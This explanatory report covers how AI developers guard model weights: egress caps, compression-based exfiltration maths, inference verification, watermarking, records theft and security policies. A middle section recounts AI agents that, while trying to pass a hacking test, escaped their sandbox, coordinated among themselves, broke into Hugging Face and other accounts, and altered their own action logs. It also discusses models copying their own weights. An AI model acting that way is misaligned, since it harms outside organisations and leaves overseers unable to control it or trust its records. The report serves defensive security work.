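An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for using one to protect model weights. He pointed out that weights are very large files, unlike source code or a dissident's emails. He suggested that, at the extreme, a cap might keep the weights from leaving even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run the model.

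A cap on the total data leaving a data centre limits theft by any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of anything, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

An egress limit counts every byte that leaves, whoever receives it, so a thief cannot get around it by opening more accounts, as they could with a limit on each customer's requests. It also slows a theft before anyone responds, which an alarm for unusual traffic does not. RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap at SL4, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software cap.

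A company that sells access to a model can't set the upload cap to zero, because its customers need to receive answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* assumes that a developer's total output is roughly the same size as its best model's weights. Brown and colleagues' figures fit this. They assume 100 million daily users who each receive 10 pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total, and a model with 3.6 terabytes of weights. A cap just high enough for those users would let a thief take all the weights in 1.2 days if the thief could use all of the traffic.

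Anthropic limits outbound traffic and can block suspicious traffic when its systems detect unusual bandwidth use, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025). The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing weights without being detected first would be very difficult. Setting the limits also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

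Any such cap needs exceptions, because a developer has to send the full weights to a new region whenever it starts selling its model there. A thief who can approve an exception can bypass the cap. Anthropic lists two-person authorisation among the same protections, which it designed against non-state attackers.

### Size, speed and the chance of escaping notice

Brown and colleagues model a thief who has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server that answers customers. He has to send them out among the model's ordinary answers, to accounts he controls, before anyone notices:

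days needed = compressed size ÷ usable outbound data per day

chance of escaping notice = (1 − p)^(days needed)

Here p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on a given day. The usable outbound data per day is the number of accounts the thief controls, times the output each account receives in a day, times the share of that output that can carry stolen data.

The paper writes the compressed size as M × c, where M is the original size, and describes c as the "multiplicative reduction" in size. The formula works only if c is the fraction of the original size left after compression. The paper's table uses c this way, with a value of 1/32. Entering 32 instead would wrongly imply that compression makes the theft 32 times slower.

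The next table applies the formula to the paper's rough assumptions for a model like GPT-4: 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output usable, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. The first two figures are upper limits.

| What each user receives in a day | Full file | File compressed to 1/32 | Chance of escape, full file | Chance of escape, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
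| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | Over 99% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99% | Over 99% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51 times, more than the compression does. A developer can avoid much of this danger by generating images, voice and video on separate machines. The servers that hold the language model's weights then only need to send out text, and the developer can cap the bandwidth between them and the other machines.

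The model underestimates the risk of detection for fast thieves. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes the same daily chance of detection whether the thief sends a megabyte or a terabyte, although a large transfer should be easier to spot. It also leaves out the computing that compression requires on the victim's servers, which might attract attention.

### How far weights can shrink

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much more, because he can repair the damaged copy later with further training.

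Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model whose weights consist of 1.5 billion numbers called parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. After they trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to create the original, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model that started from random weights and received the same training scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

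The results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% with sevenfold compression and to 48.5% with slightly more than tenfold. But the researchers repaired this model with only a twentieth as much training, so the test can't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress. Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, seemed to survive 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model could still answer questions. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, claimed "up to" 16-fold compression, while the 2026 abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold. The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from one small model, tested mainly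 on one exam. Defenders should plan for it anyway, because compression methods will probably improve, but the higher figures are still a guess.

Compression saves less when the weights are already stored at low precision, and many developers run their models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file by a factor of only 3.5, so a one-terabyte file at 4 bits would still take up nearly 290 GB after compression.

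Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model so that its weights had less regular patterns. This made compression 3–10% harder, which is of little use against a 14-fold reduction. Another defence changes the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, but that recovering all the layers at once was much harder.

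### Shorter answers and lower limits

Defenders can also use compression. Text written by a language model is predictable, so a small model at the receiving end can rebuild it from much less data. Rinberg, Carrell and their co-authors compressed such text to about 18% of its size with an ordinary open model, and to about 10% with versions trained on particular topics. A developer could therefore lower its cap on outgoing data roughly tenfold and still send customers the same text. But if a thief can compress the weights 14-fold, that would more than offset the lower cap.

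The same researchers tested a much tighter limit, in which the strong model sends out only yes or no. Anthropic's Haiku, the weaker model, drafted an answer, asked Anthropic's Opus, the strong one, ten questions about it and then revised it. Among problems that Haiku had failed but a stronger model could solve, the revised answers solved 23–72% of the easier ones and 7–38% of the harder ones.

At ten bits per answer and 100 million answers a day, the strong model's servers would send out 125 megabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of weights would therefore take about 22 years, or 500 days after 16-fold compression. But customers would get a much worse product. Haiku also did better on a set of competition maths problems when it answered its own questions, so some of the improvement did not come from Opus. This design might suit a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell in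 the usual way.

### Re-checking the model's answers

Instead of reducing traffic, a defender can reduce the share of it that a thief can use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to check that answers really came from the model. They assume that the attacker fully controls the server that produces the answers. Their system, called inference verification, works in three steps:

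1. A gateway outside that server logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged answers at random and runs the same model on them with the same seed.
3. The trusted server flags any token that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce.

With the seed fixed, the model should give almost the same answer every time. Small rounding differences between runs could change only about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can therefore change very little of an answer.

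The check left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity usable for theft on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. This is an upper bound, and a real thief would probably manage less. But the researchers measured the bound on ordinary chat prompts and accept that an attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open.

The paper gives two false-alarm rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, while the introduction gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. The lower rate is probably intended, because the paper's graphs show false alarms in percent. The rate applies to each token, so an honest answer of 500 tokens would produce about five false alarms at the higher rate. At the lower rate, there would be one false alarm in every 20 such answers. Even then, a security team would have to look for patterns across many answers instead of investigating every flag.

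Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the trusted server can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time. The server also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, 460 random checks give a 99% chance of picking at least one of them, however many answers the service sends.

### One terabyte under each defence

Rinberg, Karvonen and their co-authors consider a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about 1,000 GB a day. The table also includes the effect of compression and an illustrative 1% daily chance that the defender discovers the theft another way.

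| Case | Usable data per day | Days needed | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, no re-checking | 1,000 GB | 1 | 99% |
| Full file, with re-checking | 5 GB | 200 | 13% |
| 16-fold compression, with re-checking | 5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |
| 160-fold compression (untested), with re-checking | 5 GB | 1.25 | 99% |

Re-checking makes a near-certain theft likely to fail, but 16-fold compression undoes most of that protection. To bring the thief's chance back down to 13%, the developer would have to cut its traffic from 1,000 GB a day to 62.5 GB, or raise the daily chance of discovery from 1% to about 15%. Faster detection looks more realistic, because cutting traffic that much would probably drive customers away.

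The 0.5% figure applies only to a thief who wants to stay below the flagging threshold. A thief who doesn't mind being caught can send as much as the cap allows until someone stops him. At 1,000 GB a day, a security team that took two days to respond to the first alarm would be too late. Re-checking therefore needs either a cap low enough to give people time to respond or a system that automatically holds back suspicious answers.

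### Ways around the limit

These calculations assume that nobody carries the weights out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, so a technician with access to the file and a free port could carry out in an afternoon what would take 200 days to send over the network. An egress limit makes guards and searches more important, because physical theft is then the faster route.

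The calculations also assume that the network has no other route out. Developers' own machines, maintenance tools and backup services may have connections that the cap doesn't cover. Backups are a particular problem because a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected service needs only the key from the main servers. A typical key is 32 bytes long, which is too small for any practical egress limit to stop. The developer has to keep such keys in a separate system and also limit what leaves the backup service.

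The developer has to add up the traffic from every copy of the model, because a thief could take a different part of the file from each. Suppose the model runs in ten regions, each of which sends out 1,000 GB a day with re-checking. A thief who had broken into all ten could copy the whole file in 20 days instead of 200, or in 1.25 days with 16-fold compression. On a service such as Bedrock, only the cloud provider can set the cap and count the traffic, and a dishonest employee of the provider might be able to raise the cap.

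Inference verification depends on a trusted server and accurate logs. If a thief can predict which answers the server will check, he can hide weights in the others. If he can change the logs, the server will check answers that nobody received. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target, but it only has to send out verdicts, so its cap on outgoing data can be far lower than the cap on servers that deal with customers. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme can't protect weights by itself. It also doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier receives only genuine answers.

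### Tracing a stolen copy

A watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner recognise a copy. It can help the developer find out where and when a theft happened, though it doesn't slow the thief down. Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit message into one layer of a model, enough to record the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, so a developer could quickly mark every copy differently.

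The researchers then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, and could still read the whole message without errors. Brown and colleagues call watermarking the most promising defence they studied. But they did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose, and they report no test on compressed weights. The thief in their scenario compresses the file and then repairs it with a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as much as they used to test the watermark.

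The developer also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark. The mark would therefore help after a public leak like those of LLaMA and Mistral, but not if a state ran the model in secret.

### The same limits applied to records

The last table compares how long different files would take to leave the example service. It uses one kilobyte for a short record, such as a name, address and account number, and one megabyte for a patient's file.

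| What the thief takes | Size | At 1,000 GB a day | At 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's file | 1 MB | 0.1 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10,000 short records | 10 MB | 1 second | 3 minutes |
| One million short records | 1 GB | 1.4 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Weights after 16-fold compression | 62.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| Full weights, or one million patients' files | 1 TB | 1 day | 200 days |

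A limit on outbound data that would keep the weights from getting out for more than six months would let out 10,000 people's details in about three minutes and a 100-megabyte fine-tuning adapter in about half an hour.

Re-checking answers doesn't suit records either, because it can confirm that an answer is genuine but not that the person who received it was entitled to it. If a thief requests a chart with a doctor's password, a trusted server that repeats the request will get the same correct chart.

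Egress limits can still slow bulk theft from a hospital. If its records system normally sends out 1 GB a day, and egress is capped at that level, stealing a million full patient files would take 1,000 days. But if the hospital discovered the theft halfway through, the thief would already have half a million complete files.

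## AI agents as intruders and as insiders

AI agents, like people, can steal files. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or opening websites, until it finishes a task. An agent can be an intruder that breaks into a system from outside, or an insider that misuses access its operator gave it. An insider agent might copy its own weights.

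If a criminal uses an agent against a hospital, the criminal is the attacker and the agent is a tool. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents, which were insiders at OpenAI, broke into another company without being asked to and so were also intruders there.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test in which a model must write a working attack that exploits a known software flaw. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

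Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI states in an August technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and began exchanging messages through a program that OpenAI had provided for installing software. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached it through an unknown flaw in the same program.

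Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents in training had left each other messages since May. An alert on June 27 led staff to the ExploitGym test, but staff decided not to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator rights over the installation program. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found another way out the next day.

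| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of machines |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
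| July 20 | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its investigation, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face.

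The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also opened five customer datasets that appeared to be related to ExploitGym or an older test, CyberGym. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which counted three partial datasets. Hugging Face's count of five is probably more accurate because it comes from a detailed reconstruction.

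Hugging Face found that the agents read no customer records except technical data about search queries, and that no other customer models or datasets were affected. An extortion gang with the same credentials would probably have looked for more to steal, so the small loss is weak evidence that the company's defences protected the rest.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the attack. When investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

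OpenAI took longer to notice. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems led to the investigation that revealed the connection.

### The open door at Modal

The agents launched much of the attack from Modal, a cloud provider for AI developers. A Modal customer had left open an interface that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandbox, an isolated area for testing programs. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI agrees in its report.

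This was a misconfiguration on the customer's side, like the ones at Capital One and SquareML. But the agents also used the sandbox as a base for attacking someone else, so a customer with nothing worth stealing could have been just as useful to them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the sandbox was associated with CyberGym. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents entered with publicly exposed credentials. The agents used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read the other two.

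### Breaking in to pass a test

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research give a different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check their method. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

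The three researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which joined the attack. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked when it inferred the motive. But they had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

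On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, a motive that earlier threat models did not list. The attacker's calculation fits them poorly because the datasets had little resale value and no agent could go to prison. A company therefore can't assume its files are safe just because no criminal would pay for them. The threat of punishment can still influence the people who run the agents, but OpenAI's staff did not know the attack was happening.

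### What agents change in the attacker grades

RAND grades an operation partly by how many skilled people it needs, and AI agents can do some of those people's work. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry based on a security company's findings, describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. According to the entry, this previously required a team. The claim is second-hand, but it concerns the kind of attack that matters most for records, in which a small group targets many organisations.

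Cheaper labour makes more hospitals worth attacking. In the earlier illustration, a gang spent $3,000 on each hospital and expected a net gain of $4,600. If agents cut the cost to $500, the expected net gain would rise to $7,100. The gang would then break even at a success rate of about 3.5%, down from about 9%.

For weights, by contrast, the gang's main problem is its low chance of success. Even if agents cut the cost of an attempt from $2 million to $200,000, the gang would still expect to lose $680,000 at a 0.1% chance of success. It would need a chance of about 3.5% to break even, so agents would have to make the gang much better at breaking in as well as lower its costs.

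OpenAI's July disclosure cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. These tests provide some evidence that agents are becoming more capable. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence, because the agents faced a real company's defences and found flaws that nobody had told them about.

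This is still only one case, and a criminal might struggle to repeat it. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time per task than its customers can buy. The cost of the attack is not public, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models just to analyse what the agents had done. An attack on that scale might cost far more than the $500 in the hospital example, at least until computing gets cheaper.

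Agents also shorten the time defenders have to respond. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. RAND's SL2 examples set update deadlines of one to three weeks, which look slow against an attacker that can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours. On July 19, agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a flaw that was already public.

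AI agents lack much of the capability that separates a state (OC4) from a criminal gang (OC3). They could plausibly help with three of the eight attack vectors that set OC4 apart from OC3: backdoors in security products, model extraction and side channels. The other five, such as armed break-ins and placing a trained spy among job applicants, mostly require people on site or influence over an organisation. An agent could offer an employee a bribe by email, but someone would have to supply the money and the employee would have to accept.

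Agents also cannot quickly create the footholds in networks and suppliers that a leading state has built over decades. They could therefore give a lone hacker nearly the technical skill of an OC3 gang without making him an OC4 attacker. If a shortage of skilled staff limits how many OC4 operations states can run each year, agents would let them run more.

### Models that copy their own weights

In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. The July agents did not do this when they left their sandbox. The model was still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting it down. If a model were running elsewhere, its developer could no longer switch it off, monitor it or retrain it.

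Training may produce a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Such a model might copy itself to avoid being shut down or retrained, or, even without any tendency towards self-preservation, because a copy elsewhere would help it finish a task. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common as training continued.

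To escape in this way, a model would need several things, only some of which the July agents obtained.

| Requirement | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A route to the internet | Agents found more than one |
| Administrator rights at the developer | Agents gained them in part of OpenAI's research systems |
| Storage outside the developer | Agents used another organisation's account |
| Access to unencrypted weights | Not shown |
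| A way to move terabytes | Not shown; one stolen file was 731 MB, less than a thousandth of a terabyte |
| GPUs on which to run the copy | Not shown |

Agents reached credentials for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets in its rented cloud, so they may have been closer to the weights than the table suggests. OpenAI later moved the research models' weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. On July 29, six days after reporting that all programs using these models had stopped, it found and shut down one more version. A developer can have trouble securing its weights because it doesn't know where every copy is running.

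There is much less evidence about whether a model would try to escape. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study of hacking tests tried to cheat in 8–14% of cases. In about half of its cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These findings show that models sometimes break rules to complete a task, but not that they try to take their own weights.

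The July investigation did not settle this either. It did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful, and the investigators could not question the research model themselves. OpenAI ran its own experiments after the incident and reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These experiments measured attacks on infrastructure in general, not attempts to copy weights.

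### Which insider defences still work

Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat". In their SL5 draft of March 2026, they note that defences against such models largely overlap with those against states, but the draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI. The overlap makes sense because a limit on outbound data restricts spies and models alike. The draft also keeps AI-run experiments outside the isolated systems that hold the weights, so an agent that took over its workspace would still have to cross another barrier to reach them.

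Least privilege also works on AI models. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the installation program, which let them find each other's messages. Separate credentials and storage for each agent would have made the message board much harder to create.

Other defences, such as background checks and the threat of losing a salary, work only on human insiders. Requiring two parties to approve an action also protects much less if both are copies of the same model, because if one copy would approve a theft, the other probably would too. Two randomly chosen employees are very unlikely to both help a thief, but over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. The second approval therefore has to come from a human or a very different system.

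RAND's OC3 grade treats a skilled team and an insider as alternative threats. The agents at OpenAI combined the two, because hundreds of them attacked from a starting point inside the network. A developer that has prepared for each threat separately may not be ready for both at once.

Logs also need extra protection. In small tests, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but either way, developers should keep a log that agents can't change.

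Developers can monitor a model more closely than they can monitor an employee. The July agents often described their cheating openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI plans to monitor such text more widely. Such monitoring works only if the reasoning continues to reflect what the agent does. When a cloud provider hosts the model, the developer may not be able to monitor it. On Bedrock, models run in an account their developers can't enter, so a misbehaving model would be an insider at Amazon, and Amazon would have to detect the misbehavior.

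A hospital faces a similar problem with an agent that summarises charts. The agent needs patients' records but not the hospital's model weights, and a limit on outbound data wouldn't stop it from sending out a single record, because the file is too small. The hospital can let the agent read only the records of the patient whose doctor is using it, and block it from sending anything outside the charting program. An agent that books appointments or writes to insurers would be harder to contain, because its job includes sending patients' details to other organisations.

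## What laws and company policies require

An AI developer that loses its model weights has fewer legal duties than a hospital that loses its patients' files. The hospital has duties to those patients and to a regulator, while the developer's are mostly to governments. Much of the protection the developer is required to provide comes from its own policy, which it can change.

### Security duties for records

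The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital is a controller, and its cloud provider is usually a processor.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk to the people concerned, given current technology and the cost. It lists encryption, replacing names with codes, and regular testing as examples, but does not set a fixed list of required measures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove the measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were adequate.

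Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and needs a contract with each. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions, allow audits, and make the processor delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor needs the controller's permission to bring in subcontractors. If the controller gives it in advance, the processor must still announce each new subcontractor and give the controller a chance to object. A company in Fireworks AI's position would therefore have to tell European customers about an outside cloud that held their users' data.

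In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Under federal guidance, a cloud provider is one of these companies even if it stores only encrypted files and has no key. The law's Security Rule requires each organisation to analyse its risks and adopt "reasonable and appropriate" measures, considering its size, costs and the likelihood of harm. An organisation can do without encryption if it documents why encryption is unreasonable and uses a suitable alternative. In January 2025 the health department proposed making encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with few exceptions.

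The GDPR and HIPAA cover different files. If someone describes their symptoms to a consumer chatbot, the log is health data under the GDPR, but HIPAA usually doesn't apply because the chatbot company is not working for a hospital or insurer.

### Who must hear about stolen records

Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR deal with breach notices. HIPAA has a separate rule for them.

| Question | GDPR | HIPAA |
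|---|---|---|
| When must a supplier tell its customer? | Without undue delay | Within 60 days |
| When must the organisation tell the regulator? | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 60 days for 500 or more people, otherwise once a year |
| When must it tell the people affected? | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is probably high | Within 60 days, unless it shows a low probability that the data were compromised |
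| Does encryption help? | It need not tell people if the thief can't read the data | It need not tell anyone if the encryption meets federal guidance and the key is safe |

HIPAA's 60-day limit for sending breach notices is an outer limit, and an organisation that could send them sooner must do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rule so that controllers would have to report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, within 96 hours.

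Relief for encrypted data helps a hospital whose backup disk is stolen if the key was stored elsewhere. It would not have helped in most of the thefts described earlier, because the thieves received the files in plain text.

### France's fine for two telecom companies

In January 2026 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined the telecom company Free Mobile €27 million and its sister company Free €15 million. In October 2024 an intruder had accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including bank account numbers.

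CNIL found that the login procedure for the companies' remote-access network was too weak and that their detection of abnormal behaviour was ineffective. It accepted that no company can remove all risk, but basic security measures would have made the attack harder. CNIL also faulted the companies' email to customers, which left out information people needed to understand the consequences and protect themselves. Free Mobile had also kept former subscribers' data for too long without good reason, so the thief could take records that should have been deleted.

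The fines the state collected come to only €1.75 per contract, but Article 82 also lets people claim compensation for the harm they suffer. The 2023 court ruling accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. HIPAA gives patients no such right to sue, so they have to rely on other laws.

Suppliers that process data for their customers, known as processors, can be fined too. In March 2025 the British regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million as a processor under a law derived from the GDPR. Hackers had entered through an account without multi-factor authentication.

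### Which thieves AI developers plan for

Most of developers' obligations to secure model weights began as voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 developers whose policies cover weight security. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law.

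AI developers' policies usually require stronger security once a model becomes capable of a certain kind of harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The policies differ in which thieves that security is meant to stop.

| Policy | Thieves it covers | Thieves it excludes | Cloud provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (superseded) | Criminals, terrorists, activists, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that process weights, untargeted state campaigns | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, insiders with access to those systems | Unclear |
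| Anthropic, July 2026 | No list; keeps the earlier protections | No list | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with stronger security for models that speed up AI research | Leading states, for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly Google's own employees |

Anthropic's 2025 policy set out the ASL-3 Security Standard. It excluded targeted state operations from its scope on the ground that further tests should confirm the model would add little to such a state's ability to do harm. That may be right for a model whose main danger is help with known weapons, since a leading state has its own weapons scientists. The reason is weaker for a model that could speed up AI research or find software flaws, because a state might want those abilities very much.

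Anthropic had a different reason for excluding insiders with access to the weights. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger that concerned the company required many people to use an unguarded model, and a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft. But one insider who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model. The leaks of LLaMA and an early Mistral model both began with people who had legitimate copies.

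The standard did not make clear whether it covered the cloud provider's staff. It covered "internal employees" and corporate spies, and a technician at Amazon might be neither. If Anthropic counted the technician as an insider, his administrator rights on a machine that processes weights would put him in the excluded group. The standard required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, but outsiders could not see how Anthropic had applied this to the clouds that sell Claude. The current text has no such requirement, although a designated officer must review major deployment contracts for consistency with the policy.

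Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more open about the tradeoff between security and innovation. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but considers higher security unjustified because automated defences could limit the damage and stronger measures would slow innovation.

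The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. But Google DeepMind may treat weaker security as adequate if it matches what other developers give similar models, or release the weights openly if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. The levels follow RAND's goals rather than its detailed measures, so two developers could both claim SL3 with different defences. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports Security Level 2+ but criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement.

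Because Google both develops models and owns data centres, it can apply the same background checks and access rules to its researchers and its technicians. Anthropic lacks this advantage and has to negotiate the checks and rules with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its High capability threshold. If a model under development reaches the Critical threshold, work should stop until OpenAI has safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework groups its security measures by type, such as access management and supply-chain security, rather than by attacker, so it is unclear whether OpenAI expects them to stop a foreign intelligence service or an employee of its cloud provider.

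### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy used "if-then commitments," which required the company to introduce stronger safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a threshold. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that the safeguards met the standard, although it could use equivalent interim measures.

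Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since July, keeps this division:

- The company will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.
- Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is a recommendation to the industry, for models that can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone.
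- A separate roadmap sets security goals, which are "not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade its own progress in public.
- A Risk Report every three to six months describes the threats, the protections and any noteworthy changes to them.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it cannot yet make a strong case that a highly capable model is safe and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model.

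For theft, this argument depends on what else a thief could steal. If three developers have equally good models and one guards its weights badly, better security at the other two mostly sends the thief to the third. Google DeepMind gives the same reason for saying that its recommended security levels are of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. But if one developer's model is clearly ahead, a thief can't steal an equally good one elsewhere, so that developer's security matters even if everyone else's is poor. Anthropic's promise for when it leads reflects this, though the promise applies only as long as the company believes its lead is significant.

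thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic decides for itself which safety arguments are good enough. For security this goes slightly too far. The promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 is a real floor, and the policy requires the company to report noteworthy departures from the practices it describes. The criticism fits the higher levels better, since a company that never reaches SL4 would break no commitment in the policy.

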